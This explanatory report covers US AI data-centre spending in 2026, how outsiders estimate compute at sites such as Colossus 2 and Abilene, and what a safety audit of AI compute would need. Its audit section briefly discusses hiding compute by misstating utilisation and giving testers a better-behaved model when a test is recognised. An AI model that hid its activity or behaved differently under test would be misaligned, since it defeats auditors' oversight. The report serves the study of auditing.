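# The scale of AI data-centre investment in the United States and whether it can be audited for safety

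## What an audit of AI compute would have to establish

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial-intelligence systems. American companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on such sites. The money buys *compute*, meaning computing power used for AI, which people count in chips, in electrical power, in dollars or in calculations performed. Outsiders can watch the buildings go up, but they see very little of what the computers then do. Regulators, investors and safety researchers would like to see more, and what they ask for often goes by the name of an audit. The word covers at least four questions:

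1. How much compute exists?
2. Who uses it?
3. What does it run?
4. Does that work meet a safety standard?

Answering one question does not answer the next, and the evidence becomes harder for an outsider to obtain further down the list.

### What a data centre contains and who controls it

AI work runs on specialised chips, many of them graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Engineers pack the chips close together so they can exchange data quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, reports in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that one standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 of these chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws about 10, according to the same report. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal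 plates on the chips, and large chillers outside the building expel the heat. Power comes from the grid or from gas turbines on the site, usually with diesel generators in reserve. Epoch estimates that Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, will need about as much electricity as Seattle and $32 billion of construction and computing equipment. A visitor learns little from walking through such a place. Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* (2026) describes a tour of a data centre where the reporter found racks, cables, cooling systems and almost no activity.

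The building, the chips and the AI model can each belong to a different company. Digital Realty, the company Axios visited, builds data centres and leases space in them. A cloud company may fill that space with chips and rent out time on them. The developer that trains the model is often only a tenant. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to parent companies that own very large numbers of chips but use some of them for other purposes. SpaceX trains its own models and also rents capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google. What an auditor can learn therefore depends on which company it asks. A landlord knows how much power a tenant draws, and a cloud company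 knows which customer had which chips, but often only the developer knows what ran on them.

### What the chips do

A model is a large network of connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. A *training run* is one continuous job that adjusts those weights. In *pre-training*, the model processes a very large amount of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model's predictions are wrong. In *reinforcement learning*, which usually comes afterwards, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and an algorithm uses the grades to adjust the weights further. Researchers also run *experiments*, most of them much smaller, to test a design before committing months of chip time to it. *Inference* means running the trained model for customers or the company's own staff.

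Training and inference used to be easier to tell apart. Generating the attempts in reinforcement learning is itself a kind of inference, so an observer who knew only that a cluster was running a model could not tell whether it was serving customers or training a successor. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from techniques applied after pre-training and from extra compute at the time of use. The final run that produces a released model may also be a minor part of research spending, as Epoch AI estimates it was at OpenAI in 2024. An auditor who checks only the big pre-training run therefore misses much of the work that makes models more capable.

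### Counting chips and finding their users

A *financial audit*, the most familiar kind, answers none of the four questions. An accountant checks that a company's accounts are fairly stated, which gives readers good reason to trust its figure for capital expenditure, the money it spends on long-lived assets. But that figure combines buildings, power equipment and chips, so two companies that each spend $10 billion can end up with very different amounts of computing power.

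A *capacity estimate* uses evidence from outside a data centre to estimate how many chips it contains. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. It then studies the images alongside permits and disclosures, and uses models to estimate each site's power capacity, compute and cost. Converting power to chips takes some care because a site's total power also covers cooling, lighting, networking and losses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes a separate approach, which starts from the sellers' earnings reports and adds up the chips they have delivered. To compare different models of chip, Epoch AI divides each one's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100 and states the total in *H100-equivalents*. Neither approach needs the operator's permission, which is a great advantage, but both still rely on what companies choose to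 disclose.

An audit of AI compute would have to establish who uses the chips, as well as how many exist and who owns them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so Anthropic hardly appears in that count. Epoch AI separately estimates that Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. The range for Google DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million, mostly because of uncertainty about how Google internally divides its chips among its AI laboratory, cloud customers and other products, which more satellite images would do little to reduce.

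### Working out what ran

Suppose an outsider knows that one developer had sole use of 100,000 H100 chips for 90 days. Elon Musk's company xAI was the first to have a cluster that large, in Memphis in July 2024. The outsider would still have to establish what the chips did during those 90 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on how states could check each other's AI activity, calls the step from locating a data centre to determining its use "a large leap".

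They split the task in two. The *operator*, who runs the chips, declares its workloads to a *verifier*, an outside party. The verifier then has to establish that the declared work really happened as described, and also that the operator left nothing out. *Verification of a training run* belongs to the first half: it confirms a specific claim, for instance that a given model came from given data and took a given number of operations. The second half is *compute accounting*, in which the verifier adds up the declared workloads and compares the sum with all the work the chips could have done. Both halves rest on one piece of arithmetic:

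operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

An operation (FLOP) is a single floating-point calculation. Peak speed is the number of operations per second in the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that peak which the workload achieves, and it always falls well short of 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier step to finish. For the H100 the peak is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds. At 35% utilisation the cluster performs

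100,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is about seven times the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, its large 2024 model, and about 27 times the threshold at which EU law presumes that a model could pose systemic risk.

Outsiders have a fair chance of estimating the number of chips and the dates, but utilisation is much harder to see. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts the usual range for language-model training at 20% to 60%. Even if everything else in the example were known exactly, the answer could fall anywhere from 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 4.6 × 10²⁶. The number format matters too, since 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the chips' peak speed.

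A misstated utilisation rate can hide a large amount of compute. If the operator declares one training run at 35% utilisation but the cluster averaged 50%, about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations go undeclared. That is enough to train Llama 3.1 405B three times, and the declaration would still look ordinary.

A second calculation can check the first. For most language models, the number of training operations is roughly six times the number of active parameters (the weights in use at each step) times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods typically agree and differ by a factor of two at most. However, developers guard the size of their models and datasets more closely than their hardware figures. The hardware formula is also limited because it gives only a total and does not show how the operations were used. A total of 2.7 × 10²⁶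 operations could equally come from one very large training run or a few hundred experiments.

### From a true number to a safe model

A verifier could establish that the model took 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that the operator hid nothing, and still not know whether the model is safe. Baker and colleagues state that even robust proof that a model stayed under a compute limit, or under some score on a risk test, needs a separate analysis of whether the limit or the test addresses the danger that prompted the rule.

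That analysis is closer to a *safety audit*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety audit as independent verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. Checking a training run only establishes whether claims about operations are true, but the evaluation in a safety audit requires someone to choose the standards.

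Safety audits also depend on compute accounting. A developer keeps many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor can examine the flagship thoroughly, find it well controlled and never learn of a riskier system running on other hardware. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to see how a company allocates its chips. They argue that if a company cannot account for its compute, it may not understand its own activities, or it may be trying to mislead the auditor. They treat financial auditing as a model for handling confidential material, but also as a warning, because firms such as Enron and Wirecard collapsed despite being audited. In January 2026 they judged that safety audits strong enough to address deliberate deception were not yet feasible.

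### Checking training or checking products

People who want training runs checked as well as finished products argue that product tests miss some risks. Baker and colleagues point out that testing public products would miss large uses that never become public, such as unsafe research or a cyber-attack operation. A dishonest developer might also recognise the test and give the tester a better-behaved model. Some questions concern a model's history, such as whether someone trained away its safeguards and left it open to misuse. Brundage and colleagues add that a model can cause harm even if no outside customer ever uses it, since developers may deploy dangerous systems only internally and thieves can steal the weights. Erben and colleagues note that a developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, when a regulator could still act on the estimate, whereas a product test requires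 a product. Large runs also need thousands of chips, so there are relatively few of them to check, and many products depend on each one.

The main argument for checking AI products and their uses is that the number of operations used to train a model is only loosely connected to how dangerous it is. Even Erben and colleagues, who favour compute thresholds, say that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, and that further training of an existing model with little compute could one day break it. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts training compute as an imperfect stand-in for now but asks for an alternative based on capabilities. The argument for checking how a model is used is that the same model can be harmless behind good filters and dangerous with new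 tools and looser permissions. Brundage and colleagues describe this effect and want checks in high-risk settings alongside the audits of developers they propose. Baker and colleagues warn that inspecting training carries risks too, since careless verification could expose trade secrets, hinder innovation and centralise power. How much weight those risks deserve depends largely on how much harm a model can do before anyone outside the company has used it. Those who would inspect training and those who would check products and uses start from different guesses about that.

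## Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in 2026

Companies listed on American stock exchanges publish quarterly results that include capital expenditure. These figures are the easiest evidence about AI data centres for an outsider to obtain, because they require no satellite images, building-permit searches or consent from the operator. But spending is only indirect evidence about chips, and totals for the same quarter differ depending on who calculates them.

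The four largest operators of data centres are Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, and Facebook's parent Meta. Together they spent about $201 billion to $210 billion from July to September 2026, and they plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year.

### What the companies reported

Meta spent $34.91 billion in the quarter and forecast $135 billion to $145 billion for the year (Meta earnings release, 2026). Alphabet spent $51.4 billion, more than double the roughly $24 billion of a year earlier, and kept its forecast at $195 billion to $205 billion (IBTimes UK, *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*, 2026). Microsoft's spending rose from $34.9 billion to $45.2 billion (CNA, *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*). Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts to expect about $170 billion for the calendar year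 (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion. Its third-quarter figure below comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the four companies' spending.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Change on third quarter of 2025 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | +118% | about $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | +114% | $195–205bn |
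| Microsoft | $45.2bn | +30% | about $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | +80% | $135–145bn |
| All four | $210bn | +84% | $720–740bn |

Growth looks similar over longer periods. Amazon spent $128 billion in all of 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), so its 2026 forecast is a 72% increase. The four companies together spent $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $257.4 billion in the same months of 2025, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), an article on a Turkish investment site.

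The forecasts are somewhat uncertain, even this late in the year. Amazon had bought $175.7 billion of property and equipment by the end of September, according to the Turkish article. That leaves about $44 billion of its forecast for the fourth quarter. Amazon spent more than $75 billion in the third quarter, so it will exceed the forecast unless it cuts quarterly spending by some 40%. Alphabet, by contrast, must increase its spending from $51.4 billion in the third quarter to between $63 billion and $73 billion in the fourth to land within its forecast range, by Fitzgerald's calculation. Meta needs to go from $34.9 billion to between $49 billion and $59 billion. These gaps could offset each other in the four-company total, but a single company's forecast is likely to be off by several billion dollars.

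### Why the totals differ

Microsoft is the clearest example of how the definition of capital spending changes the total. Its $45.2 billion for the quarter includes finance leases, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт*. A finance lease is a rental contract that gives the tenant most of an asset's value over its useful life, so accountants treat it much like a purchase on credit, with payments spread over several years. Without the leases, the cash Microsoft paid for property and equipment was $39.4 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026).

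The growth rates differ far more than the totals do. Microsoft's broad figure rose by 30% in a year, while its cash figure rose by 103%. Working backwards from that 103%, cash purchases a year earlier were about $19.4 billion:

- third quarter of 2025: $34.9bn in all − $19.4bn in cash = $15.5bn
- third quarter of 2026: $45.2bn in all − $39.4bn in cash = $5.8bn

The remainder, which consists of leases and probably some equipment that arrived before Microsoft paid for it, shrank by almost $10 billion. So Microsoft's cash spending doubled partly because the company paid for more of its equipment up front. The amount of equipment it took on grew much more slowly. The cash figure is more useful for assessing Microsoft's bank balance, but the broad figure is better for estimating compute, since a leased GPU calculates as fast as one that Microsoft owns.

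Amazon's total varies for another reason. The company reports its purchases after subtracting proceeds from equipment sales and incentives. In the twelve months to September, Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion, and its free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus spending on property and equipment, was minus $42.4 billion, according to its earnings release (Amazon, 2026). Its net purchases were therefore $210.7 billion. For the third quarter alone, Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays figures from the *Financial Times*, gives $75.8 billion, apparently the net amount. Fitzgerald includes Amazon's finance leases and gets $78.7 billion.

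The published totals differ because they use different measures of spending. Fitzgerald's $210 billion uses the broad figure for every company, while the *Financial Times* total of $207 billion uses the lower figure for Amazon and the broad one for Microsoft. Counting only Microsoft's cash purchases, instead of its broad figure of $45.2 billion, would reduce the *Financial Times* total to about $201 billion. The nine-month totals, Fitzgerald's $515 billion and the Turkish article's $496.7 billion, differ for the same reason, and Microsoft alone accounts for about $12 billion of the gap.

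Even the broad figures are not fully comparable, because the companies count leases differently. Meta adds the principal payments it made on finance leases during the quarter, while Microsoft appears to add the full value of leased equipment when a lease begins. If both leased identical servers on the same day, Microsoft would count their full value immediately and Meta would count the payments over several years.

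### What the money buys

All of these figures are worldwide totals that include data centres abroad, so quoting $720 billion as American investment in AI overstates that investment. The size of the overstatement cannot be calculated from the table, because the forecasts are not split by country.

These figures also include spending that has little to do with AI. D'Innocenzio notes that Amazon's $220 billion covers robots, semiconductors and satellites. By Fitzgerald's count, the company's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, took $51.1 billion of the third-quarter total, or about 65% (he writes 73%, which doesn't fit his own numbers). That business stores files and runs ordinary websites as well as AI.

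Alphabet gave more detail in remarks that Fitzgerald reproduces, saying that the vast majority of its spending went on technical infrastructure to support AI. Servers and networking equipment, with useful lives of about six years, made up 65% of that infrastructure spending. The other 35% went on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. A building paid for in 2026 may therefore house several generations of chips, since servers bought that year will be obsolete early in the 2030s.

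Microsoft's spending leans further towards chips. ServerNews reports that about 75% of it in the quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, up from about two thirds in the previous three quarters. Part of that increase reflects higher prices, which raise capital expenditure even when the company buys no extra chips. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites Hood as saying that the spending included higher memory and storage costs.

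Rented capacity is harder to attribute because its accounting treatment depends on the contract. Microsoft spent less than it had forecast because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, which suggests that at least some of the computing power it rents counts as capital expenditure, presumably through finance leases. Under an ordinary service contract, a company that buys time on somebody else's machines records the cost as an operating expense, and the machines stay in the owner's accounts. Amazon lists Meta and OpenAI among the companies that signed new cloud agreements with it during the quarter. Whatever Meta runs under its agreement adds to Amazon's capital expenditure, not Meta's, so nobody could work out from the four totals how much compute Meta has.

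Quarterly accounts also get less scrutiny than annual ones, which outside accountants check in full. Alphabet's quarterly report to the American securities regulator contains unaudited financial statements (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). The headline numbers are probably sound, because the company's finance chief signs the report and false statements carry legal risk.

### Spending that sits in other companies' accounts

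The same filing lists obligations far larger than Alphabet's capital expenditure for the quarter. Alphabet has committed to buy $924.4 billion of goods and services in the coming years, including chips, servers, electricity and video rights. It has signed $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that have not yet begun. It has also given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for data centres and power equipment belonging to other companies. According to Rijo, this means Alphabet pays the bills if the tenants don't.

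The purchase commitments equal more than four years of capital spending at the 2026 rate, but they include electricity and video rights, which will never be counted as capital expenditure. The guarantees cost Alphabet nothing unless a tenant defaults, but they can determine whether a data centre gets built, because a lender who doubts a young AI company will lend with Google's backing. The data centre's owner then reports the cost, and Alphabet's capital expenditure does not change.

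Meta has gone further and moved part of its own construction into separately owned projects. Fitzgerald describes the arrangement for two sites, in Louisiana and Texas. It works roughly like this:

1. Meta takes a 20% stake in the projects, and outside investors hold the other 80%.
2. The owners pay for construction, at an expected cost of $41 billion. Meta's share is $8.2 billion, which leaves $32.8 billion for the others.
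3. Once the buildings are ready, Meta becomes their tenant. It starts paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029.
4. The rent then enters Meta's accounts. If accountants class the contract as a finance lease, the repayments will count towards capital expenditure as Meta defines it. Otherwise they will be running costs.

During construction, $32.8 billion of the $41 billion cost of buildings for Meta's use is missing from Meta's capital expenditure. Fitzgerald writes that he does not know whether the other $8.2 billion, Meta's 20% share, will appear as capital expenditure or elsewhere on its balance sheet. The arrangement is public, and there are ordinary reasons for it, since Meta gets the use of the buildings without raising all the money itself. But the totals in the table understate construction on Meta's behalf, and the shortfall will grow if more companies build this way.

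Ordinary borrowing is easier to follow, because what a company buys with borrowed money still appears in its capital expenditure. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and the software company Oracle issued $218 billion of highly rated bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Microsoft's inclusion is odd, because Hood said on the company's earnings call that it had not used its access to the debt markets. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds in the third quarter alone, plus $12.4 billion from selling new shares. Borrowing does change who bears the risk of the spending.

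### Builders outside the four

The four-company total also leaves out some very large projects. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to *Financial Times* figures reported by Finance.ua. Adding that to the four companies' forecasts gives between $808 billion and $828 billion, though the SpaceX figure may well include spending on rockets and satellites. The same article says SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on Colossus in 2027, which is more than three times its 2026 figure and more than Amazon plans to spend this year. The 2027 figure is a second-hand report of a plan and needs better support before anyone adds it to a total.

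Oracle, by contrast, expects its capital spending to peak in its current financial year and the next, and has pledged to raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing for AI through its 2030 financial year, CNA reports. Spending by specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which rent chips to AI developers, adds to the total.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue provides a check on the four companies' reported spending that does not depend on their own bookkeeping. A GPU that Microsoft records as capital expenditure is also revenue for Nvidia, whether Microsoft buys it directly or in a server built by another firm. The two sets of accounts should rise and fall together, but they will never match. Nvidia also sells to SpaceX, Oracle and buyers abroad, and it earns nothing when Alphabet or Microsoft installs chips of its own design. Its financial quarters end about four weeks later than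 those of the four companies, and its revenue excludes buildings, which take about a third of Alphabet's infrastructure spending. The comparison can therefore expose a boom that exists only in the buyers' accounts, but it is too coarse to settle whether the right total is $201 billion or $210 billion.

Nvidia is also not an entirely independent source. Meta has announced plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua. When a seller helps its customer raise money, the resulting sales are still real and just as useful for estimating how many chips exist, but they are weaker evidence that the customer can afford the chips.

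### Forecasts for 2027

Most of the companies have described their 2027 spending plans without giving figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expects a significant increase and promised details with the next results, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). Meta says it is still working on its budget and will keep investing aggressively.

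Banks and analysts have been bolder:

- Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers, the operators of the largest cloud data centres, could spend up to $1,163 billion, in figures that LaC News24 reports.
- Morgan Stanley expects $1.2 trillion of cloud capital spending worldwide, according to a September headline that Yicai runs beside 陆's article.
- Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars from the four companies is likely, unless the industry seriously slows the pace of AI development.

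These forecasts seem to agree, although they don't all measure the same thing. Fitzgerald's covers four named companies, while Morgan Stanley's covers the world. They also rely on much of the same information, since analysts base such estimates largely on what the companies tell them. Spending of a trillion dollars would be 35% to 39% more than the 2026 plans, a much slower rate of growth than in the past year.

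In October 2026, investors were arguing about whether the companies would spend the money. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had a combined free cash flow of about -$45 billion in the third quarter, compared with $36.4 billion a year before. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day. Analysts expect its free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Pessimists argue that companies in this position need lenders and shareholders to stay patient, and Oracle's cap on new financing shows that a builder can decide it has borrowed enough.

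The companies' reserves and contracts are reasons to expect the data centres to be built anyway. Bank of America's forecast for 2027 implies that the hyperscalers will spend about $163 billion more than their operations bring in, but Alphabet and Meta alone held $348 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. Both have stopped buying back their own shares, which had cost them more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Alphabet has also committed itself to many of its purchases, and Hood says that demand for Microsoft's computing capacity still exceeds supply. A sharp cut in 2027 would therefore more likely come from a decision to spend less than from a lack of cash. Even with enough money, the companies may not get working capacity on schedule. Microsoft had $18.6 billion of free cash flow in the quarter but spent almost $5 billion less than it had forecast because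 its suppliers were late. It also lowered its spending plan for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion.

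## How outsiders measure the Colossus 2 data centre

Capital expenditure figures cover a whole company, so measuring the computing power at one site requires studying the site itself. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is one of the most closely watched sites. Elon Musk's company xAI began building it in early 2025. SpaceX has since absorbed xAI, but Epoch AI still lists the owner as SpaceXAI, a name xAI used briefly. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, with about 946 megawatts (MW) of IT power. IT power is the electricity the computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling and lighting. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

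### Reading the satellite images

From above, an AI data centre can look like a warehouse until its cooling equipment is installed. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the organisation's analysts look for rectangular units with fans on top, a row of diesel generators along the building and a nearby electrical substation. Low-resolution images, available about every three days when the sky is clear, are good enough to date land clearing and new roofs. Counting fans requires a resolution of about 30 centimetres per pixel or finer. Epoch AI gets such images only sporadically, so its dates can be later than the actual events.

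Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists what the analysts saw in Memphis and the IT power they inferred:

| Date | Visible at the site | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | 121 chillers; gas turbines in place but not fully connected | no figure |
| 19 October 2025 | turbines apparently connected, little construction around them | 239 MW |
| 13 January 2026 | a first bank of large cooling fans almost complete | 239 MW |
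| 6 April 2026 | first bank running, a second about half built | 490 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | roof of a third building half complete | 946 MW |

### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power the chips can use. Epoch converts one into the other with a simple formula:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

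The overhead corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that estimates a unit's capacity from features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of its fans. In September 2025 it estimated that the 121 chillers at Colossus 2 could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each.

Epoch tested the method on a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. The analysts counted seven cooling towers in an aerial image, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and their model estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

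The method failed badly on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin. The analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, so the model gave 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres are harder to measure. A single one can hold tens of thousands of chips, but they have no obvious fans outside, and Epoch's cooling model does not cover them.

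Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be double or half the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The errors have been smaller in practice. Where Epoch had another value to compare with, such as a chip count, the model's output fell between 77% and 118% of that value. However, Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference values, so the comparison is weaker evidence of accuracy than an independent test would be. Epoch also claims that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For Colossus 2, that would be a range of 676 MW to 1,324 MW.

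### Permits and turbines

A data centre with diesel generators or gas turbines normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application often states the number and size of the machines. Colossus 2 draws power from gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Cleanview, which tracks power projects, says the turbines are at a former Duke Energy plant, with transmission lines running to the data centre.

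Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, reports that Mississippi's permit covers 41 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* reports that analysts counted 89 turbines on the site, which could deliver about 2.5 GW. Both figures can be right, because Mississippi lets SpaceX run extra turbines temporarily and phase them out by July 2027. An estimate of the data centre's size based on the permit would be about half of one based on the turbine count, though some of the turbines are presumably spares or meant for unfinished buildings.

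A permit can also come after the construction it is supposed to authorise. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* reports that Mississippi's environmental regulator alleges a SpaceX subsidiary started earthworks before a required stormwater permit covered them, and is seeking about $6.1 million in fines over three sites.

The capacity of a grid connection is even harder to measure from outside. Around the start of December 2026, the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional electricity utility, connected Colossus 2 to its network. Musk said this would provide almost a gigawatt of additional power, but Skidmore notes that the utility did not confirm the figure or say how much power was immediately available.

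### Where the 946 megawatts come from

After all this counting, the figure of 946 MW comes mostly from SpaceX. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration document, the S-1, with the securities regulator, and false statements in it carry legal liability. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX's S-1 describes a first cluster of about 210 MW, a second of 220 MW and an expansion of more than 400 MW. Epoch takes these figures to cover AI servers alone, so it adds 14% for the other computing equipment:

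210 + 220 + 400 = 830 MW of server power

830 × 1.14 ≈ 946 MW of IT power

The S-1 presented the last 400 MW as the next phase of expansion, and Epoch used images to judge whether SpaceX had carried it out. By mid-June, the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines could support about 900 MW. Epoch concluded that the expansion had happened on time.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the cooling and the turbines would look the same if the chips were late. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also tracks data centres, wrote in 2025 that GPUs become operational some time after the building that houses them, and that xAI still had to raise the money for the GPUs it wanted to install at Colossus 2. Drones with thermal cameras can help establish whether a site is running, and Epoch uses some drone pictures of Colossus 2.

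### From megawatts to chips

The S-1 also lists 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors and 330,000 of the newer GB300. Nvidia uses "GB200" for a module that contains two GPUs, but the power figures indicate that SpaceX was counting single GPUs. Dividing 210 MW by 110,000 gives about 1,900 watts per processor, close to the 1,833 watts that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists for a single GPU with its share of the server. Each GPU has about 2.53 times the peak speed of an H100, so the 440,000 at the site are equivalent to about 1.11 million H100s.

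Epoch has no chip count for most data centres, so it infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months earlier, then divides the site's power by the power each chip needs. Compute estimates made this way can be much less certain than the power estimates behind them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), a running list of changes to the dataset, records a correction in November to a Huawei site in Wuhu, China. The power estimate changed only from 199 MW to 197 MW, but the compute estimate fell from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 because Epoch had changed its view of which chips the site contained.

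Epoch also estimates the cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion. It multiplies IT power by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt, so the figure isn't an independent check on SpaceX's reported spending.

### How the estimates have held up

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as the first gigawatt-scale AI data centre, with 550,000 Nvidia GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported Epoch's reply that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling, too little to run that many chips at full power even in winter. SpaceX's S-1 later supported Epoch, listing 430 MW of server power across the first two clusters, with the rest still to come. Because SpaceX had no reason to understate its capacity to investors, this is the best evidence that satellite images can reveal an inflated claim.

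Epoch's forecasts have been less accurate than its measurements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published in November 2025, forecast that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW in February 2026. Epoch later estimated that the site had 490 MW in April. In January, it had moved the forecast date to May, which was much closer.

Epoch's estimates can also be compared with SpaceX's quarterly results. The company reported a total computing capacity of 1.0 GW in the first quarter of 2026, according to a table by Bavto (2026); 1.4 GW in the second, according to SiliconANGLE (2026); and 1.7 GW on 30 September, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*. Epoch's estimates for Colossus 2 and the older Colossus 1 nearby (340 MW) added up to about 0.83 GW in April and 1.29 GW in June, which were 17% below the company's first-quarter figure and 8% below its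 second-quarter figure.

Part of that gap is a matter of definition. Heffernan writes in *SpaceX* that the company reports "nameplate compute draw", the number of GPUs installed multiplied by the power each can draw. This figure can include chips that are still waiting for electricity, and Skidmore says it is unclear how much of the Memphis capacity is still waiting. Heffernan may not be a fully reliable source, since he also describes 1,632 MW at a Meta site in Louisiana as live, while Epoch projects that figure for 2028.

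Delay explains more of the gap between Musk's figures and Epoch AI's estimates in autumn. Musk said on 25 September that 550,000 GPUs were working at Colossus 2, a quarter more than the 440,000 in Epoch AI's estimate. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed the site at 946 MW, second to the 1,037 MW New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. A later version of the dataset raises Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and ranks it first again. The margin of error is 40%, so either ranking could be wrong.

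### Stargate on paper and in Abilene

In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres. OpenAI later gave its size as 10 GW. The first large site is in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch judged from a satellite image that the first two buildings were probably running by late September 2025. In November 2026, Epoch estimated the site's IT power at 824 MW and its cost at $31.2 billion, and it expects no further growth there.

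That makes Abilene about 6% of the promised money. It accounts for about 8% of the promised power if the 10 GW refers to IT power, and nearer 12% if that figure includes cooling and other overheads. Stargate was always meant to include other sites, and Epoch projects 1,750 MW at a second one in New Mexico in 2028, which would bring the two to roughly a quarter of 10 GW. An announcement on this scale describes plans for many sites, some without a building yet, and satellite images can only confirm them one site at a time.

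Abilene is the better documented of the two sites. Epoch AI has six sources on its power capacity, including the cooling equipment, the gas turbines, the substations and a report by Crusoe, the site's developer. These sources imply a total power of 139 to 190 MW per building, including cooling, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

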